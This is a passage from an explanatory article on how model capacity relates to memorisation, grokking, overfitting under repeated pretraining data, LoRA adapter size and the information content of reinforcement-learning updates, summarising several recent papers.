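Models slightly too small to memorise every label could still learn the task almost perfectly, so gradient descent had found something more compact than a list of answers. Models well above that size had room to memorise every label, but they still learned to answer new questions as soon as they fitted the training questions. Grokking began only in considerably larger models.

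Song and Ye explain this by the relative speeds of memorisation and generalisation, which they measure separately. The memorisation time is the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, that a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on the same number of random labels. The generalisation time is the number it needs to reach 99% on held-out division questions. The model should learn the rule before it can memorise the answers if generalisation is faster, and memorise first and grok later if memorisation is faster.

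### How fast models memorise

The memorisation time depended almost entirely on the capacity fraction f, which is the number of bits in the labels divided by the number of bits the model can store. Results for different models and datasets fell roughly on one curve,

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs

for f between 0.018 and 0.513. A model with twice the necessary capacity (f = 0.5) takes about 3,100 epochs, one with four times the capacity takes about 190, and one with ten times takes about 37. Surplus capacity therefore makes memorising faster as well as possible.

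To compare the two processes, Song and Ye fitted another pair of laws to the ten primes from 97 to 139, using a selected range of capacity fractions. With P for the number of parameters, they are

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

For p = 113, these laws give the following times.

| Parameters | Capacity relative to the labels | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
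|---|---|---|---|
| 138,000 | 2.5 times | 1,400 | 190 |
| 221,000 | 4 times | 140 | 110 |
| 552,000 | 10 times | 14 | 40 |

Memorisation time and generalisation time both fall as models grow, but memorisation time falls much faster at first. The two are equal at about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed to store the labels. The laws also imply that generalisation becomes faster than memorisation again above about 5 million parameters, because memorisation time levels off near three epochs while generalisation time keeps falling.

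Across the ten primes, the model size at which the measured times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began in all ten runs. It also predicted the onset better than the memorisation size alone. But it was typically 48% too high, so it predicts how the onset changes between primes better than the onset's exact value.

### Datasets too large to grok

A larger prime p means more training questions. By the fitted laws, memorisation then takes longer and generalisation takes slightly less time, so memorisation is faster over a narrower range of model sizes. That range should disappear at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that value, no model should grok consistently, however much surplus capacity it has.

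Song and Ye tested this prediction on larger primes than those used for the fit, and found that it was right about the trend but only roughly right about the limit. The range narrowed, but a few model sizes still grokked in all ten runs at p = 173, 181 and 191. None of the sizes they tested did so at 193, 197 or 199, although grokking still occurred in 30 of the 190 individual runs at p = 199.

### Weaknesses of the race

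Some of the delays that count as grokking are very short. A model size qualifies if, in every run, training accuracy reaches 99% at least one epoch before test accuracy reaches 98%. In repeat runs for p = 113, all ten models with about 138,000 parameters met this standard, but the shortest delay was two epochs. Under the fitted laws, generalisation should be far faster than memorisation at this size. Test accuracy may have trailed slightly behind training accuracy while the model learned the rule, which could happen without any memorisation first. This might also explain why grokking seems to begin earlier than the laws predict.

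The location of the crossing also depends on how one measures memorisation. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on. Turning it off made the measured memorisation times two to fourteen times shorter, which would move the crossing towards smaller models. The generalisation time and the onset of grokking also come from the same training runs, so the high correlation between them is not a fully independent test.

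The evidence is weaker when other settings change. With different amounts of weight decay, Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the onset in only 19 of 42 cases. The two were still correlated, but including the crossing did not detectably improve predictions of the onset based on the prime and the weight decay. Tests with different depths and starting weights gave too few usable cases to draw conclusions. All the models were small, and all the tasks were modular arithmetic, where one exact rule answers every question, unlike in most real datasets.

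### What capacity would need to be combined with

For p = 113, the capacity estimate gives a sensible minimum model size for memorising the labels, but it does not predict whether a larger model will memorise them before it generalises. That depends on how long memorising and generalising each take. The solution the model has at the end of training also depends on its biases, such as those towards small weights or simple functions. Predicting overfitting during training would therefore require accounting for capacity, learning times and these biases together.

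The speed of memorisation is the easiest of these to add, because Song and Ye could estimate it from the capacity fraction. They had to measure the speed of generalisation by training models on the task, and their attempts to derive it from theory did not reproduce how it changes with the prime and the model's size. For a new kind of data, the sizes of the model and the dataset are enough to estimate how long memorising the labels would take, but not to predict whether the model will learn the rule first.

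## Repeated data and small adapters in language models

Song and Ye's small models were trained on every question hundreds of times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, but developers may soon have to repeat it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Counting bits should help developers choose how often to repeat the text and, after pretraining, how many weights to train when adapting a model to a task.

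### Why the first pass is different

In a single pass over the data, the model predicts each batch of text before training on it, so the training loss is also a test loss. Each batch's accidental features push the weights in some direction only once. The accidental features of later batches push in other directions and partly cancel the first push.

When a model trains on the same text repeatedly, accidental patterns in that text push the weights in the same direction on each pass, and the effects add up. Training reinforces a pattern in the same way whether it recurs because the text is repeated or because it is a regularity of English.

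A model trained on a huge corpus can also store only a small fraction of it. The model discussed earlier, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, could hold less than a thousandth of its corpus. But a small model trained on a small enough corpus could memorise all of it. Small models need about 5 bits to encode a token of web text, so at a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.4 parameters per unique token could store its whole corpus.

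### From discounted tokens to an overfitting penalty

The early reference on repetition is Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their model with 8.7 billion parameters finished with only 0.5% higher loss after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. They summarised their results by giving repeated tokens a discount. With U unique tokens and r repetitions after the first pass, the data are worth

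U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

fresh tokens. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.

Under this formula, repeating data can stop lowering the loss but never raises it. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise when they used too many epochs or parameters, but they left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

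Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × r × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the experiments. The penalty is zero for a single pass. It fits the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula does, although Lovelace and colleagues had not used those runs to develop it.

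The ratio N/U is roughly proportional to the container account's ratio of capacity to data, because the number of bits a model can store per parameter is roughly constant, as is the number of bits in a token. But the penalty multiplies this ratio by the number of extra passes over the data, so a large model that makes few passes can have a smaller penalty than a small model that makes many.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each formula specified for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The last column of the table is based on an assumed capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter and an estimate of the information in the corpus from each model's test loss.

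| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Epochs | Test perplexity | Capacity ÷ data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens count as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 | 1.2 |
| Discounted tokens | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 | 3.8 |

Lower perplexity means better predictions, so the model with the largest surplus of capacity did best. It also made the fewest passes.

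### Passes multiplied by the ratio

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect of repetition more directly. They compared each model trained on repeated text with a model of the same size trained on the same number of fresh tokens. Across models with 23 to 361 million parameters, the extra loss was close to

0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = r × N/U

A model with 300 million parameters that makes eight passes over 300 million tokens has a z of 7 and an extra loss of about 0.16 bits per byte. For the model with 8 billion parameters, a second pass over its 15 trillion tokens would give a z of 0.0005. If the formula held at that scale, the extra loss would be far too small to notice.

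The formula also reconciles earlier findings about model size that seemed to conflict. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for the model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for the one with 2 billion. When they gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed near 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that if a small model can train on repeated specialised text without overfitting, a larger one trained on as many tokens per parameter probably can too.

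These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model overfits only when its capacity exceeds the total information in its training data. At 5 bits per token, a billion tokens contain about 5 billion bits. A model with 127 million parameters can store roughly a tenth of that, or a little more counting its embedding table, yet its test loss started to rise after 15 epochs.

The result also depends on the order of training, not just on the ratio and the number of passes. Chai and Xiong changed only the order, keeping the model, the text and the number of epochs the same. Training on each portion of the corpus many times in a row raised test loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole corpus each time. It also nearly closed the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text, so the damage was not ordinary overfitting. The model had probably lost much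 of what it learned from earlier portions.

Overfitting also depends on the kind of text. A small model trained for 16 epochs on computer code ended with a test loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest value, while the test loss of one trained on books had not started to rise. Counting bits correctly predicts at least the direction of this difference, because code has fewer bits per token and a model can store more of it.

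The effect of corpus size is less settled. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the best number of epochs rises with about the square root of the number of unique tokens per parameter, so a corpus ten times as large should allow about three times as many epochs. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained a model of fixed size on 10 to 100 million tokens and found the lowest test loss after 9 to 14 epochs at every corpus size. They located the minimum within each run, whereas Chai and Xiong trained a separate model for each number of epochs, which may explain part of the difference. In both studies, test loss kept improving well past the first pass, but the compression bound of Qiu and colleagues was tightest after about one pass over 100 million tokens.

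### Stronger weight decay

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, whereas pretraining usually uses a mild setting of 0.1. Kim and colleagues asked how well one could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With weight decay at 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each size. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together.

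| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, test loss fell steadily as models grew. It followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters and loss in nats, which gives about 3.60 at 300 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion. At 5 bits per token, the corpus contains about a billion bits, and the largest model could store five times that. This excess capacity raised test loss when weight decay was mild, but came with lower test loss when weight decay was strong.

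Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced their constant P by about 70%. Strong weight decay made models worse when they saw each token only once, but it helped with 250 million unique tokens and a large compute budget. In that setting, the best configuration found with their formula reached a perplexity of 23.1 with mild weight decay and 20.3 with strong.

The container account could explain the effect of weight decay as a reduction in capacity. This is plausible, since Song and Ye's strongly regularised transformers stored only 0.785 bits per parameter. But the account would then be harder to use, because researchers would need to measure capacity again for every training recipe.

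### Averaging overfitted models

Ensembles are harder to explain as a reduction in capacity. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their raw output scores. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The members of the best ensembles were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than a good single model would need, so each was more overfitted than a model meant to be used alone should be.

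Yang, Miao and Bordelon explain this by splitting the error of a model into a part that all the models share and a part that differs between them. For squared error, averaging E models gives

ensemble error = shared error + (single-model error − shared error)/E

Averaging four models keeps the part of the error they share and divides the part that differs between them by four, so if a single model has an error of 1.0 and the shared part is 0.6, the average has an error of 0.7. In a simplified linear model with random features and as many parameters as examples, Yang, Miao and Bordelon prove that the part that differs keeps growing late in training, while the shared part stays bounded. Averaging therefore removes most of the damage from long training and makes longer training worthwhile. In their language-model experiments, averaging four models lowered test loss by 0.16 nats per token compared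 with one model twice as wide, using the same amount of compute.

An ensemble can store more noise than any of its members, but that noise causes different errors in different models, and these errors largely cancel. As in Nikolaou's comparison of interpolating learners, the amount of noise stored mattered less than whether it affected the predictions.

Kim and colleagues combined repetition, strong weight decay, large models and ensembles, and estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best result. Most of the benefit does not require running several models after training, since a single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the improvement. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that a different regulariser, which adds a second prediction task with some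 input tokens hidden at random, has about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

### When an adapter runs out of room

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so comparing the bits of information they contain with the bits a model's weights can store suggests training far fewer weights. LoRA trains only a small adapter, whose number of parameters is proportional to its rank.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. It used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trained on instruction-following examples and worked reasoning problems. Each run made one pass over its data, and the comparison used the best learning rate for each rank.

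High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed the same loss curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so an adapter that is running out of capacity still learns something.

Thinking Machines Lab estimates the capacity a dataset requires by adding up the loss during the first pass, which is the prequential code length. This is about 1 bit per token for typical datasets. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could store the information in about 6 million tokens. The per-token estimate is deliberately high because it counts the bits needed to memorise the dataset, and learning what generalises may take far fewer.

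Adapters can also fall short for reasons unrelated to size. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did clearly worse than a feed-forward one with 240 million, and attention-only adapters learned more slowly even on small datasets. Tan and colleagues found that attention adapters store fewer bits per parameter, but this lower capacity should not matter when the dataset is small. On one small dataset, using many examples per update also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

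These experiments are a good test for underfitting but a poor one for overfitting, because each run made only one pass over its data, so surplus capacity had little chance to do harm. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied repeated passes, where surplus capacity has more chance to do harm. It found that when models learn from long worked solutions, many passes over a few examples improved their performance more than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. One of the models, Olmo3-7B, was trained repeatedly on just 200 examples. A model with 7 billion parameters could store billions of tokens, so those examples filled only a tiny fraction of its capacity.

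### One bit per answer

Thinking Machines Lab expected reinforcement learning to need even less room. In the policy-gradient methods it used, the model generates an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to give answers whose reward was above average. One answer together with its reward is called an episode. The experiment on a set of mathematics problems had

10,000 problems × 32 answers = 320,000 episodes

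and at one bit each, training could supply about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times as many. It did match full fine-tuning in the experiments.

The figure of one bit comes from the form of the update. The update multiplies the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the answer more likely by the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward. The model generated the answer itself, so the direction contains no new information about which answers earn rewards. That information comes only from the advantage, so an update cannot provide more information about the reward rule than the entropy of the advantage. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, this is about one bit, however long the answer.

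The actual amount of information is often much lower. If one answer in ten is right, the reward carries 0.469 bits, and if one in a thousand is right, it carries 0.011 bits. A model that never gets a reward learns nothing. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients with a single reward at the end of each episode. A method that trains the model to predict what it will observe could extract much more information from each episode.

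The limit is also on information about the reward rule, which is different from information about the training examples. Tan and colleagues trained their addition adapter with reinforcement learning and reached about the same accuracy as with supervised learning, which shows the model the correct answers. But the adapter stored only about 57 bits specific to its examples, compared with 193 under supervised learning. It stored some information about them because the model already got most sums right, and the reward reinforced the whole answer whenever it did. The planted codes rarely got this reinforcement. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training data, at most 10 of the 1,536 answers generated for it were correct.

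### Reasoning with thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) takes the argument to its extreme. Its method uses fixed random patterns to change each adapted weight matrix of a frozen model along a few of that matrix's main directions. All the matrices share one short list of trainable numbers, which set how much of each pattern to add.

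Training an adapter of 13 numbers, each 16 bits, on 7,500 school mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on new problems from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with supervised learning. With 120 numbers, accuracy rose to 95% and 84%, respectively.

The trained parameters take up 208 bits in total. The run used 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem and three passes, for a total of 90,000 episodes. At one bit per episode, the model could have learned up to 90,000 bits. It improved while storing at most 208, or about one bit for every 430 episodes. The one-bit estimate is therefore a safe upper limit on the capacity that reinforcement learning needs, but it can be hundreds of times too high.

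Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that supervised learning needs larger updates because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward vary from one answer to the next, so their effects cancel out.

Most likely, 208 bits are enough because the model could already solve most of the problems. The update may mainly change the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Larger models needed smaller updates, which fits this explanation. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists the untrained model's accuracy on these problems as 88.2% instead of 76%. The evidence from harder mathematics is firmer. Training on more difficult problems raised average accuracy on six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%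 with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2%. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance.

### Bits that generalise

Excess description length (EDL) measures how much a model has learned from its fine-tuning data that also helps on new data. Donoway and colleagues define it as the prequential code length of the training labels minus the bits the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels.

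In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no labels with one in ten flipped, suppose a model encodes the first 50 labels at 1 bit each, then learns the rule and encodes the rest at 0.469 bits each. The labels take 496 bits in total. The final model would need 469 bits for 1,000 new labels, so the EDL is about 27 bits, close to the 20 bits of the rule.

On random labels, EDL is zero if the model keeps guessing evenly. If the model trains further, memorises the labels and becomes confidently wrong about new ones, its test loss rises above 1 bit and EDL becomes negative. More generally, the code length is fixed after the first pass, so any later rise in test loss lowers EDL. EDL therefore measures overfitting as well as learning, but only after training, and its value depends on the training method.

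Donoway and colleagues also use EDL to explain how very little data can change a model a great deal. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them gives the answer yes for a certain input. A yes label would then identify the rule and remove 10 bits of uncertainty. Such a label is rare, and a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average. But a pretrained model may already have narrowed the possibilities to a few, and then one or two examples are enough to choose between them.

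*Bits That Count* measured EDL in language models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an ability the model already had took orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes took only a single example. The number of bits that fine-tuning has to store therefore depends on what the model had already learned, and can't be determined from the size of the dataset or the number of trainable parameters.

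The paper also estimates the maximum amount of predictive information that a given number of trainable parameters can absorb, and these estimates reliably predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. A count of bits can show that a model or adapter is too small for its data, but not that it is too large. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B changes about 2,700 times as many parameters as training a rank-1 adapter, yet after reinforcement learning the two methods solved about the same share of new problems. In repeated pretraining, surplus capacity hurt performance when models made many passes over the data with weak regularisation, but larger models did better with fewer passes or stronger weight decay.
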